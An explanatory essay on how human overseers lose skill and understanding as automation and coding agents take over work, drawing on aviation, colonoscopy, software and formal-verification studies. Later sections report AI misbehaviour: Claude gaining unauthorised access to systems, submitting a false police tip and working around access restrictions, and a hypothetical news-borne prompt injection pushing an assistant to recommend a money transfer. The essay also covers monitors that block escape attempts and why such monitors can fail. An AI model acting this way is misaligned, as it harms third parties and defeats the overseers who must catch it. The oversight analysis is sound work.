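In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants that computers had begun to run. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires the skill to control the plant by hand and enough knowledge of it to diagnose the fault. Both fade without practice, and automation has removed the everyday work that provided that practice. Operators therefore have less skill than before, even though they now take over only when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than usual.

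Bainbridge describes how operators might lose their skill at the controls. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the process swing back and forth. A once-experienced operator who has only watched for years may start to overshoot too, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own handling.

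Knowledge of the plant fades because people recall things more easily when they use them often. Bainbridge's example is a school subject the reader passed an exam in and hasn't thought about since. Watching the system doesn't keep the knowledge fresh. In laboratory studies, even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happened. Some managers made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

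Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. The same could be true of programming. Almost everyone with more than a few years' experience who supervises a coding agent today learned to program without one. If they supervise agents well, that is little evidence that people who start now will do so too.

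Bainbridge's five-page paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and it doesn't measure how much operators lose or how quickly. Part of the argument depends on speed, because a plant operator may have only minutes to act. Bainbridge acknowledges in the conclusion that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. Unless a coding agent has already deleted something, its overseer can usually stop it and spend an afternoon reading, which removes some of the difficulty.

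### Losing track and losing skill

An operator who struggles after taking over may have lost a skill, or may not know what has been going on. Bainbridge mentions that operators of manual plants would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

People who no longer take part in a system's decisions are badly placed to step in when it fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice in a narrow field. When the expert system failed, people made decisions more slowly, and this slowdown was associated with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening.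 How much control people had kept made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris think awareness dropped mainly because people had shifted from actively working things out to passively taking in information.

They name loss of skill as another possible cause of the out-of-the-loop problem, but their result concerns awareness. Loss of skill and loss of awareness are easy to confuse because in both cases a colleague would see someone who is slow and unsure. If a developer lets an agent work for an hour and then can't say which files it has changed, reading the record for ten minutes would fix that. But a developer who has pasted every error message into a chat for two years, and can no longer interpret one alone, needs practice, and reading the record won't help much. One way to tell which it is would be to give the developer time to catch up and then have them try again.

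### What airline pilots kept

Some flying skills fade faster than others. In a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, pilots trained until they were proficient and then stopped flying for four months. Afterward, they could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they were much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of completed steps and doing calculations in their heads.

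Airline pilots still fly, but automation now does much of the work. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator and removed the automation piece by piece. A copilot working with the researchers carried out tasks on request but gave no advice.

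The pilots could still fly by hand. Only two of the 16 ever practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, a display that tells the pilot how to steer. But with both off during the arrival, pilots strayed from their assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions, as often as when they steered by hand with the flight director on. They did worse at holding their speed after breaking off a landing, a busy moment. According to the paper's table, they strayed on 12 of 32 occasions without the flight director and 2 of 32 with it, although the paper's text reverses the two conditions.

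Next, the pilots had to navigate without the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft from one point to the next. They used radio beacons instead, a skill they had all learned in training but none still practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned in the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so nearly all still knew how to work the equipment. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven were wrong by two miles or more about where they had to give up the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

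Casner and colleagues also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three faults.

| | Altimeter lagged | Heading was wrong | Airspeed was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Worked out what the problem was | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Strayed off course or altitude, or came close to a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |

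The pilots detected almost every failure, but they diagnosed failures inconsistently and responded to them even less well. When the airspeed reading was false, all but one pilot worked out the problem, but all but one also flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times. An overseer can evidently notice a failure and still handle it badly. The detection scores probably overstate the pilots' ability, since people in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

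It is harder to say whether these pilots had lost skills, because nobody had tested them on the same tasks earlier in their careers. Skill loss is a reasonable explanation for the navigation errors, since pilots must pass navigation tests to qualify. It is a weaker explanation for the trouble with faulty instruments. Three pilots said they had never had much training in interpreting puzzling readings, and those who practised this in refresher courses did no better than the rest, so some may never have been good at it.

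During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots every couple of minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts wandered 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% of the time when they did it themselves. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their skills if they follow along while the automation works. That may be right, but inattention during the test could have caused the errors directly, and 16 pilots are too few to tell whether the errors came from inattention or lost skill.

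### Doctors before and after AI

Unlike the pilot study, research on colonoscopy has measured the same experts before and after. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

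*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

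Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Chance alone would rarely produce such a drop (p = 0.009), though its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most. However, the doctors still found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per hundred examinations.

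Other things changed at the same time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists general trends over time, a different mix of patients and the season as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against blaming AI alone. The 19 doctors may also have found fewer growths because they were busier. According to the published counts, their total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, even excluding the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived. The researchers had no comparison with similar centres without AI, which would have helped to settle this.

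Even if the AI was responsible, a change of habit is a more plausible explanation than lost skill. The doctors had an average of 27 years' experience, and three months seems too short for them to forget what an adenoma looks like. In a reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues note that another group found signs of reduced visual engagement in people who used such a tool. Doctors used to waiting for the AI's marks may search less thoroughly on days without them, which would be closer to the out-of-the-loop problem than to skill decay.

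Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse. The steady number of advanced adenomas fits that view, but the study found too few of them for this to be strong evidence. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their own work hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials.

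A Norwegian trial has since found no such drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
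| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the AI was gone, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

This is not quite a failed replication, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues tested them without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear after people stop using the tool. The Norwegian count also left out polyps under 5 mm, which a less careful search would probably miss first. The AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' detection rate while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it. Given the trial's margin of error, their detection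 rate without AI could also have fallen to as low as about 23% or risen to as high as about 31%.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after doctors began using AI, though the doctors may have been improving anyway over that time. A hospital that uses AI only on some days has reason to check its results without AI. Little evidence so far suggests that experienced endoscopists lose the skill permanently.

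### The theory of a program

A program can change every day, whereas a bowel looks much the same from one year to the next. A team can lose its understanding of a program even if nobody forgets anything, because the program has changed or the people who understood it have left.

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers mainly produce a theory of the program, which they carry in their heads and which the code and documents only partly express. People who have the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the job it does in the world, why it is built as it is, and where a new feature belongs.

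Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second team wanted to extend it and had the full code, the documentation and advice from the original team. The second team often proposed additions that ignored what the design could already do. The original team saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Later programmers worked without the original team's help. After ten years, Naur could still make out the original structure, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

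Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs, and that nobody can rebuild the theory from documents alone. A couple of cases are thin evidence for such broad claims. Programmers often take over strangers' code, and in the *Echoes of AI* experiment they did so about equally well whether or not the first developer had used AI. But those programs were small, and Naur was thinking of large ones that people keep changing for years.

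Margaret-Anne Storey, a software researcher, applies a similar idea to teams that work with AI. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) summarises her distinction between three kinds of debt. Technical debt is in the code, for example a hasty design that will mean extra work later. Cognitive debt is in the people, who have lost their shared understanding of the system. Intent debt is in the records, when nobody has written down what the system is for and why the team built it that way.

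Cognitive debt belongs to the team, so one person's ignorance doesn't necessarily add to it. If Maya doesn't know how the simulation reads its files, she can ask a colleague who does. The debt begins when nobody on the team knows. That is more likely when an agent wrote the code, because the reasons for a choice may exist only in the context of a session that has ended. When a human author leaves, the team can often still contact them.

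### Why passing tests hide the debt

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly blog posts and articles by people who work in software, to learn how these practitioners experience cognitive debt. The practitioners blame it on the speed at which agents produce code, pressure to deliver, and shallower reviews. Code review used to spread knowledge because a colleague had to understand a change to discuss it. When there is too much to read, reviewers only check that the tests pass.

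A test checks what a program does with certain inputs, so it can pass whether or not anyone understands the code. Suppose Maya's simulation has become a shared tool, and an agent speeds it up by saving each result and reusing it whenever the input file has the same name. Every test uses a new file name, so every test passes. Six months later, a colleague edits blade.csv, reruns the simulation and gets the same thrust as before the edit. Checking the file path solved Maya's earlier problem, but this time the path is correct. Anyone who knew about the saved results could explain the fault in a minute, but nobody on the team knows about them. One writer in the review describes a ten-minute fix turning into a "four-hour forensic investigation".

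Sources like these can show what worries people but not how common the problem is, which is why Tavantzis and colleagues give no counts. Many of the posts respond to Storey, who co-wrote the review, so they are not independent reports. Some writers also fear that their own skills are fading, but nobody tested this.

Some teams know that they don't understand their code. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software agents, most of them at large technology companies, and then surveyed 80 more. One interviewee had not written any code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. Another said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and added, "People have started to give up." A third knew there was "a landmine in the AI-generated code" but felt they had no choice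 but to carry on.

The agents' style made the code harder to read. Interviewees described very long functions, and old versions of code left beside new ones, so a reader had to understand both. As long as the code worked, teams put off understanding it. One interviewee said this becomes a problem when people want to reorganise the code and have no idea where to begin.

When something breaks, some teams hand the diagnosis back to the AI. One interviewee described giving the agent the bug, letting it find and fix the cause, and then running regression tests, which check that what used to work still does. This may well work most of the time, since agents are now good at repairing code. But regression tests cover only what somebody thought to test, which is how the fault got through. If the agent can't find the cause, people who have had no practice with that code have to take over, much as Bainbridge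 described.

Of the 12 practices that Lyu and colleagues asked practitioners about, this one got the lowest rating, with 53.9% calling it effective. These ratings are opinions, and nobody compared how long repairs took or how often they failed.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

In 2026 some engineers used agents to rewrite whole programs. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude as it moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the move took 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, who did most of the work with a team in support, said the AI cost about $120,000 and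 estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

No single engineer could have carefully read all of this code. Reading 535,000 lines in 11 days would mean reading nearly 70 lines a minute for 12 hours a day, and at GitHub the pace was more than 10,000 lines every working day.

The engineers may still have understood the result. For Naur, understanding a program means knowing what its parts are for and why they fit together, and few people have ever read every line of a large system. Sumner created Bun, so he had much of this understanding before the rewrite began. A rewrite in another language can keep the old design, and then most of what he knew would still hold. Gaps in understanding are most likely where the languages differ. For instance, Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves, while Rust enforces rules about which part of a program owns it.

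The published figures cover size, time and money, so they don't show how well anyone knows the new code. To measure that, someone would have to ask the engineers to predict what a change would do, or time how quickly they trace a fault without an agent, and ideally compare the results with how they did on the old version.

### Decay compared with failure to learn

The evidence that people learn less when AI does the work is considerably stronger than the evidence that experts lose what they know. Some experiments with programmers found clear gaps in learning within an hour. There are exceptions in other fields. For example, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later results from doctors who had trained with AI, though the study followed only six endoscopists.

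The colonoscopy studies come closest to a proper test of whether expertise decays, but their results conflict. The pilots' errors fit earlier findings about unpractised skills, but there is no record of how well those pilots once performed. There is no equivalent of either study for experienced programmers. A useful one would test how well they diagnose faults without AI, retest them after a year or two of working mainly through agents, and compare them with colleagues who had kept writing code by hand, though such colleagues are getting hard to find.

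An organisation can lose its understanding even if no expert forgets anything. The engineers who learned by doing the work by hand will eventually change jobs or retire, and if their successors have learned less, the team will know less than it did.

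## Can overseers stop understanding the lower layers, as programmers did with compilers?

Losing knowledge of a system harms a team only if the team still needs that knowledge. Programmers have already stopped learning much of what they once had to know, without much harm. The earliest ones wrote machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out, and had to know their machine in detail. Today compilers produce those instructions from languages such as C and Rust, and most programmers never look at them. If coding agents are like compilers, people may not need to understand the code that agents produce either.

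### The case that they can

Hasan and colleagues describe how each step up from machine code let programmers think more about the problem and less about the hardware. They cite the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who argued that engineers should take on extra complexity if it saves millions of users even a minute a day. Compilers follow this pattern, since a few specialists know machine code so that everyone else can ignore it.

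Some companies already organise AI tools this way. At the bank Morgan Stanley, a tool called Debrief summarises an adviser's client meeting, drafts the follow-up email and updates the records. This work used to take half an hour and now takes seconds. A group of specialists from several fields oversees the underlying system. An adviser who tried to learn that system would have less time for clients and would probably still understand it less well than the specialists.

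Ignoring the lower layers can even improve oversight, because attention is limited. If Maya spends her afternoon reading the agent's file-handling code, she isn't checking whether her turbine model leaves out something important, such as how the blades bend under load. Reading code is an imperfect check anyway. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people missed more than a tenth of the planted errors even in programs they had written by hand. Agents also keep improving, so there may be fewer and fewer failures to catch.

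### How an agent differs from a compiler

A programming language has a definition, so if a compiler turns `area * pressure` into an addition, anyone can point to the definition to show that it is wrong. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites CompCert, a realistic C compiler that researchers have proved correct. But no definition settles what "tidy this folder" means. If the agent deletes old drafts, Maya and the agent's developer could argue for a long time about whether it did what she asked.

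Even a language definition has gaps. In C, adding one to the largest number an ordinary integer variable can hold has no defined result. A programmer may write a safety check that relies on the result wrapping round to a negative number, but the compiler is allowed to remove that check. C programmers therefore need to know what the definition leaves out, even if they never read machine code.

Compilers are also repeatable. The same source code, settings and compiler version normally produce the same machine code, so test results still apply when the code is compiled again. An agent may write a different program each time, even from the same instructions. Many different programs can do the same job correctly, but one good result from an agent is weaker evidence about the next than it would be with a compiler.

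A bigger difference is that programmers keep the source code they wrote, while people using an agent usually keep the generated code and lose the request in an old chat. Programmers change a program by editing the source code and compiling it again, so they can discard the old machine code. With an agent, the next change starts from the generated code, so a person or an agent has to understand it. Maya could instead keep a precise description of her simulation and have an agent rebuild the program from it every time, which would be closer to using a compiler. But two rebuilds could still differ in anything the description left open.

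When a compiler can't translate a program, it stops and usually names the line. Occasionally a compiler bug silently produces wrong machine code, but so many people use the same compiler that somebody will probably run into the bug and report it. An agent that makes a mistake often still delivers a program that runs and reports that the work is done. The mistake may exist only in Maya's script, where no other user would find it.

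Compiler engineers can trace a bug to particular lines of code, fix them and send everyone the new version. Engineers can do the same with an agent's harness, the ordinary software around the language model, but not with the model itself, because no single line of code made it delete a folder. Its developer can train the model further, which may make the behaviour rarer without ruling it out.

The comparison with compilers therefore holds for the layers underneath the agent's code. Maya's script still runs on Python and the operating system, which work the same way whoever wrote the script. The comparison also holds for small jobs with results she can check completely, such as sorting a list. It doesn't hold for vague requests, or for code that people will keep using and changing.

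### What is understanding worth?

Even where the comparison with compilers fails, understanding the code may not be worth the effort. A simple calculation with invented figures shows which factors determine whether it is.

Suppose ten failures a month get past all of a company's automatic checks, and each costs €2,000 unless an overseer catches it in time. Overseers catch 70% of these failures if they understand the system and 30% if they don't. Overseers who understand the system therefore catch four more failures a month, which saves €8,000. If only one failure a month gets through, their understanding saves €800 on average. If maintaining that understanding takes €2,000 of working time a month, it is worth the money in the first case but not in the second.

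Suppose there is also a small chance each month of a disaster that costs €5 million, such as an agent destroying customer data, and that understanding the lower layers raises the chance of detecting it by the same 40 percentage points.

| Failures in a month | Calculation | Average saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten ordinary failures | 10 × 0.4 × €2,000 | €8,000 |
| One ordinary failure | 1 × 0.4 × €2,000 | €800 |
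| One ordinary failure and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster | €800 + 0.001 × 0.4 × €5,000,000 | €2,800 |
| One ordinary failure and a 1-in-100 chance of disaster | €800 + 0.01 × 0.4 × €5,000,000 | €20,800 |

In the third row, understanding is worth its cost again, but only because of a disaster that will probably never happen. The company has a 94% chance of getting through five years without one. If it does, its accounts will show that understanding cost about €72,000 more than it saved, and a sensible manager might cut that spending. But five years without a disaster wouldn't show that the risk was small, because that outcome would be more likely than not even if the monthly chance of disaster were 1 in 100.

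The gain of 40 points is generous. Participants in Oertel and colleagues' study showed a gap of only 8.5 points in errors found between hand-written and generated code. A gain of that size in catching the ten ordinary failures would save only €1,700 a month, less than the €2,000 that understanding costs. Understanding may help more in a disaster, because people are likely to be facing it for the first time, which is when the starship panel's diagram helped most. But it helps only if there is time to act, and even an expert can't do much once a command has wiped the only copy of something.

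Better automatic checks can also reduce the value of understanding the lower layers. If a new check catches nine of the ten ordinary failures, that value drops from €8,000 to €800, unless the remaining failure is unusually expensive.

### Tests

Once somebody has written a test, a computer can run it before every change without anyone needing to understand the code. But somebody has to decide what to test. A tool can look for crashes without information about what a program is for, because a crash is almost always wrong. If the program calculates a thrust of 40 kilonewtons when it should be 45, the tool can't detect the error unless somebody has specified the correct value.

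Software has a logic bug when it breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. AI can therefore help find problems that nobody wrote a test for.

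Maya could turn one of her own unwritten rules into a test, for example that a different blade angle should give a different thrust. The rule comes from engineering, so she could write it without knowing how the program works. However, the shared version of her simulation reuses a saved result whenever the input file has the same name. The test will miss this fault if it puts each angle in a new file, and will catch it only if it uses the same file for both. Maya would need to know something about how the program works, or be lucky, to write the test that catches the fault.

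### Proofs

A formal proof can cover every case instead of a sample. Somebody writes a precise statement, such as "this program never reads outside its own memory", and a person or an AI writes a proof that a computer can check step by step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) prefers such a proof to human review of AI-written code. If a language model makes up nonsense in a proof, the checker will reject it and the model has to try again.

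Experts once needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem's system used the fuzz harnesses that many libraries already come with. A fuzz harness is a small program that feeds a library random data to see whether it crashes. The system combined each library and its fuzz harness into one program, then automatically generated the statement that this program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proof, and a program called Rocq checked it. When Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the statement for the repaired version. The project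 covered 239 fuzz harnesses and found hundreds of bugs.

A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and people hardly need to read any of them. They also don't need to trust the compiler, as most programmers do, because the proof is about the finished machine code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as one reason for taking the same approach with programs for x86, a very common type of processor.

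People still have to rely on the statement being proved, the mathematical model of the processor and operating system, and the checker. Lim and colleagues made up an example in which the problem is in the statement. A small library lets programs open some data, read it in chunks and close it. The fuzz harness opens the data, reads once and closes it, and the proof that this never crashes is correct. But the library has a bug that limits each read to the total size of the data instead of what is left. If a program makes two 40-byte reads from 64 bytes of data, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end.

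Any normal program that reads in chunks could trigger this bug. An overseer who saw only that the library was "verified" would have no reason to suspect it, but one who knew that the proof covered only a single read might suspect it. The example doesn't show how many of the 123 libraries have such gaps. Lim and colleagues are also promoting their own solution, a kind of harness that covers every permitted way of using a library. They have written these harnesses for 29 libraries but left the proofs, which are harder, as a challenge for others.

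The same question came up with SP1 Hypercube, a system that lets one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. Two companies had set out to verify all of its core components. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) discusses a bug in the system and what the verification had achieved. It had established strong security properties for certain parts, a limit that matters to anyone relying on the system.

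Proofs can replace much more human checking when everyone agrees on the statement being proved. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to write a proof of that theorem in Lean, another language for computer-checkable proofs. The proof has 13 million lines, more than anyone could have read in that time.

Experts needed months to check the first, 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Someone checking whether the computer proved the right thing can concentrate on that line and the definitions behind it.

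Statements to be proved about software are rarely that short or that widely agreed on. A zkSecurity writer with about ten years in program verification explains what one proved statement means and skips the 20 lines of proof below it, suspecting that reading Lean proofs is becoming "an obsolete skill". But somebody has to get the statement right. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the definitions and statements was harder than writing the proofs, and that most of the team's time went into revising Claude's definitions until a person could read and check them.

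Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that the bottleneck has moved to specification, or setting out what the software should do. They work for a company that sells verification and would benefit from this conclusion, but their example is convincing. The head of Claude Code had Claude describe some of Anthropic's code in formal terms and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. This was a very good way to find bugs, but it didn't show that the code was now correct.

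### AI monitors

Nobody can write a statement in advance for everything an agent might do, so companies also use AI systems to monitor agents. These monitors can act faster than a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor for risky evaluations that blocks an attempt to escape the test environment before the command runs, then ends the task and alerts a human.

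Automated tools can read far more than human overseers can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an automated search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. One person spending a minute on each transcript would need about 4,000 years of full-time work to read them all.

An earlier, smaller search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access. Anthropic identified that set in August 2026, while assembling records for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. A monitor can't find a failure in records it never receives, so someone needs to know which records exist.

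People also have to judge whether a monitor's warnings are correct. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for too long. Although the monitors had detected the flaws, the reviewers still needed to understand the tasks well enough to see that the warnings were right.

Many monitors read what a model writes, including its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this may become less effective because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Some tools from Lindsey's team at Anthropic translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

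A monitor also needs rules about what counts as trouble. *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose assistant reads the news and drafts emails to clients. An attacker publishes a news item with a hidden instruction to recommend an immediate money transfer. The assistant puts the recommendation in a draft, and a busy manager sends it. Although the logs record every step, nobody has written a rule that the assistant may use news to write summaries but not to make recommendations.

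Somebody could think of that rule beforehand only if they knew that a language model can mistake text in an article for an instruction. Kumar and Jha believe a machine could enforce the rule. That may be optimistic, because deciding whether a sentence is a recommendation is often another judgement about language, which a second model could also get wrong.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On one page, from a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The police didn't know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and it had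 never reached investigators.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action that Claude took on real websites, including submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

The false tip was detected late, but that isn't evidence that anybody had lost a mental model. Few people know more about Claude than Anthropic's staff. A simpler explanation is that no person or monitor looked at the right record, so expert knowledge couldn't help. Anthropic had written in August that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards.

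The spam label kept the tip from investigators, and applying it didn't require anyone to understand language models. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. To choose that remedy, people had to know that Claude could reach real websites and that real people might read what it submitted, but not why it had filled in that particular form.

### Which knowledge the substitutes replace

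Overseers can leave machine code and the steps of a checked proof to computers. With good tests and monitors, they can also skip most transcripts and much of the code that an agent writes, particularly when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo. This spares them a lot of reading, and asking everyone to read everything would mostly lead to careless reading.

Knowing what the software is supposed to do becomes more important, since tests, proofs and monitors all depend on somebody describing it correctly. Overseers also need to know what each check leaves out. Maya can't tell much from a green tick if she doesn't know that every test used a new file. Knowing what an agent can reach also matters more, because cutting off its access to the internet or a folder limits the damage even when every check has failed.

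Somebody must also be able to examine the lower layers when a check passes but the result is still wrong. Another agent can often do this. When it can't, a programmer with a compiler problem can ask specialists who know that compiler, but nobody outside Maya's team has seen the code her agent wrote last Tuesday.

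## What must an overseer know, and how can it be tested?

If nobody outside Maya's team can examine the code her agent wrote, someone on the team has to be able to. Naming Maya as the overseer wouldn't show whether she would notice a failure or know what to do about it. Researchers and lawmakers have tried to say what an overseer needs, but mostly in general terms, so her company still has to work out what she should know about its agent and test whether she knows it.

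### What the person needs and what the organisation must provide

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they can change what the system does or its effects (causal power), know enough about the situation and about which action would help (epistemic access), can choose that action and carry it out (self-control), and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). Each condition depends partly on the person and partly on the employer.

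| Condition | From the person | From the organisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | Skill with the controls | Permission to act, and controls that work |
| Epistemic access | Knowledge of the system and of the job it does | Readable records, training and enough time |
| Self-control | Staying alert | Work that a normal person can keep their mind on |
| Fitting intentions | Wanting to find problems | No targets that reward ignoring them |

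A person who lacks one of these can fail despite having the rest. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles all day may know exactly what to do in an emergency, but if the job is dull enough, their mind will wander and they will miss the emergency.

Sterz and colleagues don't list competence among their conditions, but they expect a competent person to meet the conditions more easily and doubt that an incompetent one could meet them at all. Oversight competence gives an overseer most of the epistemic access and some of the causal power they need. A test of Maya's knowledge could therefore show that she is unfit to oversee the agent, but a good result wouldn't prove that she will succeed, because the company might not give her time to look or permission to stop anything.

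Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, break the overseer's job down further. For monitoring, they ask whether the right information reaches the overseer, and whether the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether the overseer can act and whether any available action would work in the circumstances. Anthropic's delay in finding the false police tip looks like a monitoring failure.

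This framework also spreads oversight across several people. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects an AI tool's report on one patient, a developer watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy over many patients, and a compliance officer can insist on retraining. None of them needs to know everything. But sharing the work also creates a risk. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found that each could assume the other would act, because nobody had clearly divided the responsibilities.

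### Green's objection

Both frameworks describe what effective oversight would require, but Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that people can usually provide it. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee algorithms that governments use, such as tools that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Twenty restrict decisions made without human involvement, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

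Green found little evidence that people can provide any of these protections. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. When American judges override risk scores, they frequently do so to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, but doesn't remove it.

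The rules can then do harm by making a bad system look safe. Because a person will check the algorithm's output, officials can adopt one they don't trust and blame that person when something goes wrong. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked the match more carefully, but they hadn't chosen the system.

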